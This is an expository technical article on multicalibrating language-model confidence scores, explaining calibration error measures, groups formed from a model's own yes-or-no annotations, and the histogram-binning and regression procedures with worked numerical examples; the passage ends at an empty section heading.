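# Multicalibration when a language model's own yes-or-no answers define the groups

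## Confidence scores, calibration and groups

Probability estimates are multicalibrated when they match observed frequencies within each of many groups of cases, which may overlap. *Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed this standard as a measure of fairness, so that a prediction would mean the same thing for every subpopulation that a given class of computations could identify.

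*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) later applied multicalibration to estimates of whether a large language model's answer is correct. The paper proposed defining some of the groups by the model's own yes-or-no answers to questions about a prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics. The same model thus produces the answer, supplies the first estimate of its correctness, and sorts the case into those groups.

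### Scoring an answer

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely one answer is to be correct. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish it from uncertainty, which measures how widely a model's probability is spread over the answers it might give. Each answer to a question therefore has its own confidence score, while uncertainty depends only on the question.

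An ordinary classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, and the probability it gives to its pick can serve as the score. People use substitute scores for free text because the probability of an answer is harder to use there. "Washington" and "George Washington" are the same answer with different probabilities, training on human feedback skews the probabilities of individual tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

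One way to get a confidence score from a language model is to show it its own answer and ask whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability that the model's next word is "True", divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called this score P(True) and found it well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples, but less so without them. Another score is inverse perplexity, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores about 0.71. On multiple-choice questions, the score can be the probability of the most likely option divided by the total probability of all the options. One can also ask the model to state a percentage, or sample several answers and count how often they agree.

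Any of these gives an initial score, one that nobody has yet corrected against labelled answers. Detommaso and colleagues used the first three and treat them all as heuristics with no guarantee of their own. The evidence on stated confidence supports that caution. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 how sure they were of their answers. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), stated confidence may reflect learned rhetoric rather than anything internal to the model.

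A model can also be overconfident when it judges its own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that a model was consistently more confident in answers that came from the assistant than in answers that came from the user. For one cluster of wrong answers, its confidence was close to 0 when the user gave them and as high as 60% when the assistant did.

### Calibration and squared error

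Here *X* is a prompt together with its answer, *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *f(X)* is the score. Ideally, *f* would give the true probability that each individual answer is right. Detommaso and colleagues see two obstacles. Once the question and answer are fixed, the answer may simply be right or wrong, in which case the probability is 1 or 0. Learning such a function would also require seeing every possible prompt and answer.

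Calibration is a coarser goal. It pools all the cases that have the same score and compares that score with how often the answers are right:

P(*Y* = 1 | *f(X)* = *p*) = *p*, for every value *p* that the score takes.

If confidence scores are calibrated, 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. The gap at a given score is the average of *Y* − *f(X)* over the cases with that score. The average squared calibration error (ASCE) is the average of the squared gaps, weighted by how often each score occurs.

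Mean squared error (also called the Brier score) skips the pooling and averages (*Y* − *f(X)*)² over individual cases. The two are related by an exact identity:

mean squared error = ASCE + average variance of *Y* among cases with the same score.

Among cases that share a score, the mean squared error is the variance of the outcomes plus the squared gap between the score and the mean outcome. Suppose a system gives every answer a score of 0.9 and 70% of the answers are right. The mean squared error is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Of this, 0.04 is calibration error (the gap of 0.2, squared) and 0.21 is variance. Changing every score to 0.7 removes the calibration error and leaves a mean squared error of 0.21.

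That corrected score is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because it doesn't help a user tell a good answer from a bad one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes more generally that a constant prediction equal to the overall average is already calibrated.

### Calibrated overall, wrong on each kind of question

Detommaso and colleagues illustrate the problem with prompts about the capitals of US states and prompts about academic citations for theorems in functional analysis, a branch of advanced mathematics. In an invented example, half the questions are about capitals, and the model gets 95% of them right. The other half are about citations, and it gets 45% right. Every answer has a confidence score of 0.7.

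Overall, 70% of the answers are correct, so the score is calibrated. But it is 25 points too low for answers about capitals and 25 points too high for citations. A user who relies on it will double-check answers that hardly need checking and trust citations even though more than half of them are wrong.

Scores of 0.95 for capitals and 0.45 for citations would be calibrated too, and would reduce the mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.1475. Scores of 0.90 and 0.50 would not be calibrated (their ASCE is 0.0025), but their mean squared error would be 0.15, still far lower than that of the constant 0.7. A lower squared error therefore does not show that a score is better calibrated, so people who compare systems need to look at both.

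Real confidence scores show this kind of error. Michael and colleagues found models overconfident on logic problems from the US law-school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%, and underconfident on science trivia and reading-comprehension questions, which were easy for the models. They also built a test in which only the difficulty varies. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years. When the margin was one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. At twenty years they were underconfident, with 80.5% confidence against an actual probability of 92.0%, so pooling the easy and hard questions cancels part of the error.

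A correction that uses only the score cannot undo that cancellation, because it must change every 0.7 in the same way, whether the answer is about a capital city or a citation. An effective correction also needs some other fact about the case.

### Groups

A group function *g* returns 1 for every case in a group and 0 for every other case. Groups may overlap. For example, a mathematics question that requires high-school knowledge belongs to both the mathematics group and the high-school group.

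The simplest condition to impose is group-conditional unbiasedness, which many papers call multiaccuracy. It holds when the average score in each group equals the average correctness in that group:

E[*Y* − *f(X)* | *g(X)* = 1] = 0, for every group function *g* in the collection.

The constant score of 0.7 fails this test for capitals and for citations. But a score can match average correctness across a group and still be wrong at particular values, because errors at different values can cancel. Suppose a model answers 200 mathematics questions, half with a score of 0.9 and half with 0.5, and gets 70 right in each half. The average score and the average correctness are both 0.7, but only 70% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct.

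To catch this, Detommaso and colleagues measure calibration error separately within each group. Their group average squared calibration error (gASCE) is the ASCE computed only on the group's cases. It squares the gap between correctness and score at each score value, then averages over the group. For the mathematics questions, both gaps are 0.2 in size, so the gASCE is 0.04 even though the bias is zero.

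Multicalibration is then calibration inside every group in a stated collection. Exact equality is too much to expect from finite data, so the working definition has a tolerance α. A score is α-approximately multicalibrated when

gASCE(*f*, *g*) < α / P(*g(X)* = 1), for every *g* in the collection.

If the only group contains all cases, multicalibration reduces to approximate calibration. Hebert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, and their 2018 version limited the largest error. The version that limits the average squared error comes from later work.

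Multicalibration needs more labelled data than plain calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* measures error by absolute rather than squared gaps, and proves that keeping this error below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labelled cases for plain calibration and 1/ε³ for multicalibration, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.05, that is 400 and 8,000 cases, before constants. The 1/ε³ rate applies when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. With a fixed number of groups, the rate stays at 1/ε², although the constant can double with each group added.

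### What the tolerance allows in a rare group

Dividing by P(*g(X)* = 1) allows much larger calibration errors in small groups. With α = 0.01, a group that contains 10% of all cases may have a gASCE of up to 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1. The square root of that, about 0.32, is the typical size of the error in the score. A system could give every answer in the group a score of 0.9, be right on 59% of them, and still meet the condition.

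| Share of all cases in the group | Ceiling on gASCE when α = 0.01 | Typical error at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row imposes no constraint, because scores and correctness both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between them cannot exceed 1.

Judging by measurements on real models, a ceiling of 0.1 is fairly loose. Detommaso and colleagues computed the gASCE of uncorrected scores on 16 topics from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, and averaged it over the models they tested. The averages ranged from 0.024 for history to 0.1775 for ethics, and 11 of the 16 topics were already below 0.1.

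The definition allows larger errors in small groups for two reasons. First, multiplying both sides by the group's share gives P(*g(X)* = 1) × gASCE < α, which limits how much squared error the group adds to the whole population. A small group adds little however bad its scores are. Second, a small group has few labelled cases. In a sample of 1,000, a 10% group has about 100. If those are spread evenly over ten score values, each calibration gap is estimated from ten answers, with a standard error of up to 0.16. Keeping the typical error to at most 0.1 in a group of that size requires setting α to 0.001 and finding enough data to support it.

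### When the model assigns the groups

In the 2018 definition, group membership depends on the case and not on the prediction, so changing the score does not change which groups the case belongs to. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) calls such groups "prediction-independent". Later theorists also allowed membership to depend on the prediction. The distinction rarely arises in the usual applications to tables of data, where membership is often a recorded attribute such as sex or race. A prompt and its answer have no such recorded attributes, which raises the question of what happens to the guarantee if the model under evaluation supplies them.

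A group's "dependence on the model" can mean at least five things. The same model may supply the membership rule, the answer and the initial score. The rule may use the adjusted score, which the correction procedure is still changing. Someone may choose the yes-or-no questions after looking at the labelled cases used to fit the adjusted score. The model may answer the same question about the same case with yes on one query and no on another. Finally, the model may make mistakes about groups in the same cases where it makes mistakes about answers.

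## How a model's answers become groups

Which of these dependences a system has depends on the inputs to each of its steps. Detommaso and colleagues' system starts with a calibration sample of questions and answers, each labelled correct or wrong. They leave the definition of "correct" to whoever supplies the labels, so the adjusted score estimates how likely an answer is to be labelled correct.

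Five of their six question sets come with several possible answers per question and a label for each answer. The sixth, TriviaQA, lists only correct answers, so they had a language model write four answers to each question and labelled each one by how many words it shared with the answer key. They split the data at random, using 80% for calibration and 20% for testing.

### From labelled answers to adjusted scores

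For each question, the system scores every available answer and keeps the answer with the highest score. That score becomes the initial score. In the main experiments, the score is P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. Using the same score to choose an answer and to rate it probably adds some overconfidence, since the highest of several noisy scores is more likely to be too high than too low.

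Detommaso and colleagues give examples of annotation questions, such as "Does the following prompt have to do with mathematics?" and "Is the following prompt ambiguous?" The model receives the question along with the case, and if it answers yes, the case goes in that question's group. The paper's examples are all about the prompt, although it also allows questions about the generated text. The choice matters because a case's group can depend on the generated text only if the question is about that text.

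The replies fill a table with one row per case and one column per question. In this invented example, the model supplies the initial score and the three group columns, and the last column holds the labels.

| Case | Initial score | Mathematics? | High-school level? | Ambiguous? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of x³: "3x²" | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 × 8: "54" | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
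| Who won the cup?: "Brazil" | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A group needs a definite 1 or 0, so the table leaves out how sure the model was of each yes. Sam, Finzi and Kolter kept that information in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (2025). After each answer, they asked the model roughly 50 follow-up questions, such as whether it thought its answer was correct, and recorded the probability of "yes" for each. They then used a linear model to predict from those probabilities whether the answer was correct. Their method doesn't use groups, so it has no multicalibration guarantee.

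Fitting begins by rounding the initial scores to an evenly spaced grid, so that many cases share each value. For every combination of a group and a score value, the procedure compares the score with the share of correct answers. It squares the gap and multiplies the result by the combination's share of all cases. The next patch applies to the combination with the largest product.

Suppose the calibration sample has 1,000 cases. Sixty are mathematics questions with a score of 0.8, and the model got 33 of them right. The gap is 0.25, so the group's share of the sample times the squared gap is 0.06 × 0.0625 = 0.00375. Another 20 are ambiguous questions with a score of 0.9, and the model got 10 of them right. Their gap is larger, at 0.4, but the product is smaller, at 0.02 × 0.16 = 0.0032. The mathematics questions therefore get the first patch, which lowers their score to 0.55.

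If some of those 60 questions also belong to the high-school group, the patch has changed that group's calibration error too. The procedure therefore recomputes the gaps after each patch and continues until every group meets the tolerance. Patches change only the scores, so the group columns stay the same.

Detommaso and colleagues also developed a variant, iterative grouped linear binning, that is less prone to overfitting. It patches larger sets, such as all mathematics questions with a score of 0.8 or less, and rescales their scores instead of shifting them all by the same amount. It sets aside some labelled cases and stops when a patch no longer reduces the squared error on them, even if some groups don't yet meet the tolerance.

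A new case in everyday use has no label, but it still needs an answer, an initial score and a reply to every annotation question. The system then applies the stored patches in their original order. The order matters because each patch covers only cases with a certain current score, and earlier patches may have changed that score. In the example, a mathematics question that starts at 0.8 drops to 0.55, so a later patch for mathematics questions at 0.8 would no longer affect it. Detommaso and colleagues acknowledge that the extra queries add cost and delay, and that the quality of the annotations may vary from model to model.

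### Categories instead of yes-or-no questions

The experiments used a different kind of annotation, which Detommaso and colleagues describe in an appendix. They showed questions from the datasets to StableBeluga2, a language model that is not among the four they scored, and prompted it to write a classification system with overlapping groups. It produced 23 categories in seven areas, including "Algebra", "Historical Facts" and "Common Misconceptions". MMLU already sorts its questions by subject, so for that dataset they had the model condense the subjects into fewer categories, then corrected the mapping by hand.

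To annotate a question, they listed all the categories in one prompt and asked the model which ones the question fell into. They kept the categories with the highest confidence scores from the model.

They write only that they asked "the model". This could mean that each scored model annotated its own questions, or that StableBeluga2 annotated them for all four. Their term "self-annotations" suggests that each model did its own. If StableBeluga2 did all the annotating, the experiment didn't test self-annotation in the strict sense.

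Asking one query about 23 categories takes much less computation than asking 23 separate queries, but it makes membership in each group depend on which other categories are listed. With separate queries, whether a case counts as mathematics doesn't depend on what else the system asks. Suppose instead that the model divides its confidence about a word problem into 0.45 for algebra, 0.35 for problem solving and 0.20 for basic arithmetic, and the system keeps the top two. This leaves the word problem out of the arithmetic group. Deleting "problem solving" from the list would put it in that group, even though neither the word problem nor the definition of arithmetic would have changed.

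Detommaso and colleagues see ease of extension as an advantage of annotation, but using categories weakens it. Adding a yes-or-no question only adds one column to the group table, while adding a category may change all the existing columns and requires annotating every case again.

The groups also depend on how many categories count as "most likely", and the appendix gives neither a number nor a cut-off. If the system always keeps exactly one category, the groups never overlap, so a question can't be in both "Algebra" and "Problem Solving". If it always keeps at least one, every question ends up in some group even when no category fits, whereas a model asked yes-or-no questions can answer no to all of them.

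The categories still qualify as group functions because, with a fixed list, prompt and cut-off, each question gets a 1 or a 0 for each category. But the experiment tested how well models rank categories, which is only indirect evidence of how well they would answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a prompt is ambiguous.

StableBeluga2 wrote the list after seeing questions from the datasets, so the groups depend on the data, though Detommaso and colleagues don't mention showing the model any correctness labels.

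### Questions about written reasoning

Most of the questions in the 2024 paper can be answered before the model responds. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, instead ask about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They use the resulting groups alongside topic groups. The topic groups cover areas where a provider needs calibration for its own sake, such as medicine, while the reasoning groups are meant to find errors that cancel out within a topic.

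In the main experiments, the open model Qwen3-8B writes the reasoning and the answer. In a separate call, the same model receives the question and the final answer, without the reasoning, and supplies P(True) as the initial score.

A different model, Gemma4-31B, reads the reasoning and answers ten yes-or-no questions about it. It doesn't get the original question, the final answer, the correctness label or the initial score as separate inputs, though the reasoning will often reveal much of the question and the answer. Fedorova and colleagues chose Gemma4-31B because they expected a larger model to annotate more accurately, and because it comes from a different family than Qwen3-8B.

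In the main 2026 system, the model therefore does not annotate its own reasoning. In an appendix, Fedorova and colleagues repeat the experiment with Qwen3-8B annotating its own reasoning, and again with the smaller Qwen3-4B as the annotator. With all three annotators, adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the squared error on all four question sets.

The ten questions are worded more precisely than the 2024 examples, and several specify what doesn't count. Writing "wait" counts as self-correction only if the model then revises an earlier claim. Recomputing a step or trying a second method counts as checking a claim, but restating it doesn't. The table shows how often Gemma4-31B answered yes to five of the questions across 14,609 test cases.

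| The reasoning … | Yes answers | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| expresses uncertainty about the answer or a fact it needs | 7,723 | 53% |
| treats at least two answers as plausible | 6,566 | 45% |
| retracts or revises an earlier claim | 3,940 | 27% |
| checks a key step independently | 2,414 | 17% |
| leaves a contradiction unresolved | 402 | 3% |

The group defined by unresolved contradictions is so small that the earlier tolerance of α = 0.01 would allow a typical error of 0.60 within it, even though such contradictions seem like an excellent warning sign.

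Groups based on reasoning depend on the particular attempt at a question, so if Qwen3-8B reasoned differently on a second attempt, that attempt might fall into different groups. Fedorova and colleagues allow for this by defining a case as the question, the reasoning and the response together, so a new attempt is a new case. They also ran both the answering and the annotating at temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most probable next word instead of drawing one at random.

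The method doesn't require the written reasoning to be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, and research has often found that chains of thought are not. If the reasoning contains words of doubt only because the model routinely produces them, the case still belongs in the uncertainty group. The group is useful as long as scores for such cases tend to be wrong in the same direction.

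### Groups from clusters of similar text

Systems can also form groups without asking a model questions. An embedding turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering method then groups the texts whose numbers are close.

Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, used a small language model, DistilBERT, to turn each question and answer into 768 numbers. They then repeatedly split the resulting space into cells that don't overlap. The scored model affects which cell a case falls in only through the answer it wrote. Since each case is in only one cell, they can correct each cell separately, without the repeated corrections that overlapping groups require.

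*Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) also clusters on both the prompt and the response, but it repeatedly patches the worst group, as the 2024 system does. Fedorova and colleagues build their topic groups from only the questions and any answer options. They fit the clusters on a separate sample and then keep them fixed. On MMLU this gave 39 groups, and 38% of the questions belonged to more than one. The clusters match real subjects fairly well, with 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions in the same group.

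Detommaso and colleagues used clusters for most of their published results. They reduced each embedding to 20 numbers and, unusually, clustered on those together with the model's initial confidence score for its chosen answer. Two algebra questions with almost the same wording can therefore end up in different groups if their scores are far apart.

These groups depend on a prediction, the initial score, but both the score and the clusters stay the same throughout fitting. If the clusters used the adjusted score instead, a patch could move cases between groups while the procedure was still running.

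Embeddings take less compute than annotation because they need no extra queries to a large model, but nobody knows in advance what a cluster is about. Fedorova and colleagues had to name their clusters afterwards from typical keywords and sample questions, whereas the question that defines an annotated group already describes it.

### What each part depends on

The table below covers the annotation systems of 2024 and 2026 and lists only what each part uses directly. With one exception, only the adjusted score uses correctness labels. Fedorova and colleagues also tried groups based on simple text features, such as the length of the reasoning or how often it contains words like "perhaps". They chose the cut-offs for those groups using correctness labels from a sample set aside for building groups.

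The adjusted score feeds back only into itself. No answer, initial score or annotation in either system changes when a patch does.

| Part | Scored model's weights | The case | Labels | Random sampling | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Yes | Question | No | 2024: possibly, for TriviaQA; 2026: no | No |
| Initial score | Yes | Question and answer | No | No | No |
| Annotation, 2024 | Yes, if each model annotates its own questions | Question | No | Apparently not | No |
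| Annotation, 2026 | No (Gemma4-31B); yes in the repeat with Qwen3-8B | Written reasoning | No | No | No |
| Question list, 2024 | No (StableBeluga2 wrote the categories) | Questions from the datasets, not the single case | None reported | Not stated | No |
| Question list, 2026 | No (people chose the questions) | Examples of reasoning, not the single case | None reported | No | No |
| Adjusted score | Only through the initial score and annotations | Only through the initial score and groups | Yes | Through the random choice of calibration cases | Yes, each patch starts from the current score |

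## Why the proof allows groups that depend on the predictor

The multicalibration guarantee still holds when one model supplies the answer, the initial score and the group membership, because the proof doesn't depend on how cases were assigned to a group. The correction procedure only requires two facts about a group: which calibration cases belong to it and whether their answers are correct.

### The procedure, line by line

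Detommaso and colleagues call the basic procedure iterative grouped histogram binning. It runs as follows for a tolerance α, with the rounding and stopping rule included.

1. Set *m* to 1/α, rounded up. Round every initial score to the nearest of 0, 1/*m*, 2/*m* and so on up to 1.
2. Stop if no group's gASCE, multiplied by the group's share of all cases, exceeds α.
3. Otherwise, among the sets of cases that share a group and a current score, pick the one with the largest product of share and squared bias. The bias is the fraction of correct answers minus the score.
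4. Patch the set by adding the bias to the score of every case in it.
5. Round the new score to the grid and return to step 2.

Before rounding, a patch replaces the score with the fraction of answers in the set that are correct, so the new score is always between 0 and 1.

Picking the worst set at each step is convenient but not necessary. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), the first version of the paper that introduced multicalibration, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues go through the sets in turn and patch any sufficiently large one whose bias is too big. They also start every case at a score of 1/2, whereas the 2024 system starts from the language model's own scores.

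### What one patch does to the squared error

Let *S* be the set that receives the patch and *d* its bias. For a case in *S*, write *e* for *Y* − *f(X)*, the gap between label and score. Adding *d* to the score changes this gap to *e* − *d*, and its square is

(*e* − *d*)² = *e*² − 2*de* + *d*².

Now average over *S*. The average of *e* is *d*, by the definition of bias, so the middle term averages to −2*d*² and the whole expression becomes the average of *e*², minus *d*². The patch therefore lowers the mean squared error within *S* by *d*². Nothing changes outside *S*, so over all cases

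the mean squared error falls by P(*S*) × *d*².

The same algebra applies to rounding. If the shift is *c* instead of *d*, the error within *S* falls by *d*² − (*c* − *d*)². Rounding to the grid moves the new score by at most 1/(2*m*), which reduces the improvement by at most 1/(4*m*²).

### Why the procedure stops

Roth gives the full argument in *Uncertain*, a draft textbook to which Detommaso and colleagues refer their readers. If the procedure has not stopped, some group's share multiplied by its gASCE is greater than α. That product is a sum over the score values in the group, and the grid has only *m* + 1 values, so at least one value contributes α/(*m* + 1) or more. With *m* = 1/α, this is at least α²/2. Rounding offsets at most α²/4 of this, so every patch lowers the mean squared error by at least α²/4.

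Mean squared error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so the procedure must stop in fewer than 4/α² rounds, the bound that Detommaso and colleagues state. For α = 0.01, that is fewer than 40,000 rounds, each of which lowers the error by at least 0.000025. The procedure stops only when every group meets the tolerance, so the final score is α-approximately multicalibrated.

This count depends on the grid. Without it, a patch can create a new score value, spreading the cases over more and smaller sets. Roth notes that the procedure would still finish eventually, though it might need many patches. However, the first rounding to the grid can raise the squared error by up to about α, so the claim that the procedure only improves accuracy holds only to within that amount.

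The proof does not assume that the group is independent of the initial score. It uses the group only through P(*S*) and *d*, which can be computed for any set of cases. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues remark that their analysis assumes nothing about the structure of the groups or of the true probabilities, which an adversary could have chosen.

### An example with 1,000 answers

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions, and each answer has a score of 0.8. When asked whether each question needs specialist knowledge, the model says yes for 400 of them. Its original answers are correct for 60% of those 400 questions and 90% of the other 600.

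Overall, 780 of the answers are correct, so the score is only two percentage points too high. The mean squared error is 0.78 × 0.04 + 0.22 × 0.64 = 0.172.

The system uses two groups, the yes cases and the no cases, with α = 0.005. The yes cases have a bias of −0.2, so their share times the squared bias is 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. For the no cases, this product is 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. The yes cases get the first patch and the no cases get the second.

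| | Cases | Correct | Initial score | After first patch | After second patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model says yes | 400 | 240 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model says no | 600 | 540 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mean squared error | 1,000 | 780 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.150 |

The second patch depends on the tolerance and the choice of groups. With α = 0.01, the procedure would stop after the first patch, because 0.006 is within the tolerance, and the 600 answers would keep a score that is ten points too low. It would also stop there if the yes cases were the only group. A group containing all cases would work as well as the no group, because the 600 are the only cases still at 0.8 after the first patch.

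The same model produced the 0.8 scores and the yes answers, but the calculation would be identical if a person had sorted the questions. The groups are useful only if they are related to the score's errors. If a coin toss had picked the 400 questions, about 78% of the answers to them would be correct, as with the rest, and the groups would add nothing to ordinary calibration. Detommaso and colleagues therefore recommend groups that correlate with the probability of a wrong answer.

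### Groups that the predictor determines completely

The proof even allows a group whose membership depends only on the predictor, such as all cases with an initial score of at least 0.9. Patches don't change the initial scores, so the group's members stay the same.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use groups of this kind. Their procedure gives every case a starting score of 1/2, so an existing predictor can affect the result only through the groups. They therefore add one group for each of the predictor's score values. They prove that if calibrating on these groups changes the predictor's scores a lot, the new scores are closer to the true probabilities by nearly the average squared change.

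Groups that depend on the predictor can also prevent other groups from raising the final error. Each patch lowers the squared error, but adding a group can still leave the final error higher because it can change which patch comes first. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of case, here called A, B and C, and a tolerance of 0.2.

| | A | B | C | Mean squared error |
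|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction correct | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | |
| Initial score | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.560 |
| One group: A and B | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| Add a group of all cases | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.320 |
| Also add a group for each initial score | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.107 |

With the single group, the procedure corrects A and B separately and leaves C unchanged. Adding the group of all cases makes a larger patch available. A and C both have a score of 0.2, and together they are right 80% of the time, so the procedure moves both to 0.8, which is already B's score. All three kinds now have the same score, so the adjusted score no longer separates A from B. The remaining errors are within the tolerance, and the procedure stops.

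The last row extends their example with groups for "initial score 0.2" and "initial score 0.8". B is the only member of the second group, where its score of 0.8 is plainly wrong, so a patch lowers it to 0. In this example, the groups that depend most on the predictor repair the damage.

The model's verdict on its own answer is another extreme case. Suppose the system asks the model whether each of the 1,000 answers is correct. The model answers no for 300, of which 192 (64%) are correct, and yes for 700, of which 588 (84%) are correct. That makes 304 wrong verdicts, so the model is poor at judging its own answers.

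The answers that the model says are wrong still form a valid group. The patch lowers the score of those 300 answers from 0.8 to 0.64, which reduces the mean squared error by 0.3 × 0.16² = 0.00768. The procedure only counts how often answers with that verdict are correct, and doesn't assume the verdict is true.

How much information the verdict can add depends on the initial score. If the initial score is P(True) and the system counts anything above 0.5 as a yes, the verdict is just a coarser version of the score. The verdict could add information if the initial score is inverse perplexity instead.

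### What the proof does need

According to Detommaso and colleagues, the only requirement on groups is that the system can tell which ones a new prompt and answer belong to. Each stored patch applies only to members of one group, so the system needs a fixed membership rule to compute the adjusted score.

For self-annotation, the rule consists of the model's weights, the wording of the yes-or-no question and the method of turning the reply into a 1 or a 0. Replacing the annotating model changes the rule even if the wording stays the same. Suppose a newer version says yes to only 200 of the 1,000 questions, and 45% of the answers to those 200 are correct. The stored patches would still give those answers a score of 0.6, 15 percentage points too high, because the patches were computed for the old model's groups.

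A group's definition must not use the unknown label. If a group consists of all the answers that are actually correct, the algebra still holds. One patch moves the scores of the correct answers to 1, another moves the rest to 0, and the squared error on the calibration sample drops to zero. But the result is useless for a new case, because placing the case in a group requires knowing whether the answer is correct, which is what the score is supposed to estimate.

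Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast made a year ahead. It gives each of ten winter days in a city an 80% chance of rain, and it rains on eight of them. The forecast looks far too pessimistic for the two dry days, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance, so there was nothing to correct. By contrast, the model's verdict on its own answer, however unreliable, is available before anyone checks that answer.

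Detommaso and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to prompts distributed like those in the calibration set, and not to prompts that an adversary has designed. The scores can still be correct if the mix of questions changes. If the share of specialist questions in the example rose from 40% to 70%, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 would still be right, provided the model kept answering each group as well as before. If the specialist questions got harder, the 0.6 would be too high, and the procedure would not reveal this without new labels.

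The argument so far also treats the calibration sample as the whole population. Extending the result to new cases requires enough labelled data, and the amount needed depends partly on how people chose the questions.

### What "fixed" means

Definitions of multicalibration often begin by fixing the groups, but this doesn't require the groups to be unrelated to the predictor. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023), for example, uses the phrase "Fix a collection of groups" and lets the collection contain any subsets of the possible cases.

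In a proof, a fixed group is one that is chosen and then left unchanged for the rest of the argument. A group is independent of the score if knowing whether a case belongs to it gives no information about the case's score. A fixed group can still depend on the score. For example, the rule "initial score of at least 0.9" is fixed once the initial scorer is fixed, but the initial score alone determines which cases belong to the group.

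The first line of Roth's theorem allows any model and any collection of groups, so the theorem also holds when someone uses the model to build the groups.

The term "prediction-independent" probably encourages the misreading because it sounds stricter than it is. In *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, prediction-independent groups may depend on any information available about a case, which can include an initial score from an existing model. They cannot depend on the adjusted score, and groups that use that score need a different argument.

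### A model that always says yes

The proof holds regardless of where the groups come from, so it doesn't guarantee that they are useful. If the model answers yes to every annotation question about every case, each group contains all the cases, and multicalibration is equivalent to ordinary calibration, however many questions the system uses.

In the 1,000-answer example, the only bias left to find is the overall gap between the score of 0.8 and the 78% of answers that are correct. The square of that gap is 0.0004, well below the tolerance of 0.005, so the procedure makes no patches. Every answer keeps its score of 0.8, and the mean squared error stays at 0.172. The score meets the definition of multicalibration even though answers to specialist questions are correct only 60% of the time. A much smaller tolerance would only move all 1,000 scores to about 0.78.

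A model that always answers no is worse. Its groups are empty, and an empty group imposes no condition, so the system doesn't even get ordinary calibration unless someone adds a group containing all cases.

So the theorem holds even if the annotator is useless. It guarantees calibration among the cases where the model answers yes, but it doesn't guarantee that those cases really need specialist knowledge.

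### Regression on group membership

Detommaso and colleagues also describe a method that corrects all the groups at once. It treats each group's 1 or 0 as a feature in a regression and adds a constant offset for every group that a case belongs to:

adjusted score = *f(X)* + the sum of λ<sub>*g*</sub> × *g(X)* over all groups *g*.

The method chooses the offsets λ<sub>*g*</sub> that minimize mean squared error. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, call the same procedure multiaccuracy regression.

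At the minimum, the derivative of the squared error with respect to each offset is zero. This derivative is twice the average of *g(X)* × (adjusted score − *Y*). Because *g(X)* is 0 outside the group, the average can be zero only if the adjusted scores in the group are right on average. This property, called group-conditional unbiasedness, holds for all the groups at once, even if they overlap.

The proof does not require groups to be independent of the initial score, just as a regression can use features that correlate with one another.

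For the 1,000 answers, the regression finds an offset of −0.2 for the yes group and +0.1 for the no group, which gives the same scores as the two patches. The methods agree because all the initial scores were equal. They give different results on the earlier example of 200 mathematics questions, where the errors at 0.9 and 0.5 cancelled out. With mathematics as the only group, the best offset is zero, so the regression changes nothing. Iterative grouped histogram binning corrects the two score values separately, moving both to 0.7.

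A plain linear fit can also produce impossible scores, such as 1.05 for a case that starts at 0.95 and gets an offset of 0.1. Detommaso and colleagues use a logistic version in their experiments. It keeps scores between 0 and 1 but is still designed to achieve only group-conditional unbiasedness.

Giving the regression a separate feature for every combination of group and initial score closes the gap if the groups don't overlap. If they do, the offsets can give the same new score to cases that started at different scores and belong to different sets of groups, and that score may be wrong for the members of one group who now share it. Fixing this requires checking the new scores and fitting again, which is what the iterative procedure does.

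## Groups that depend on the adjusted score

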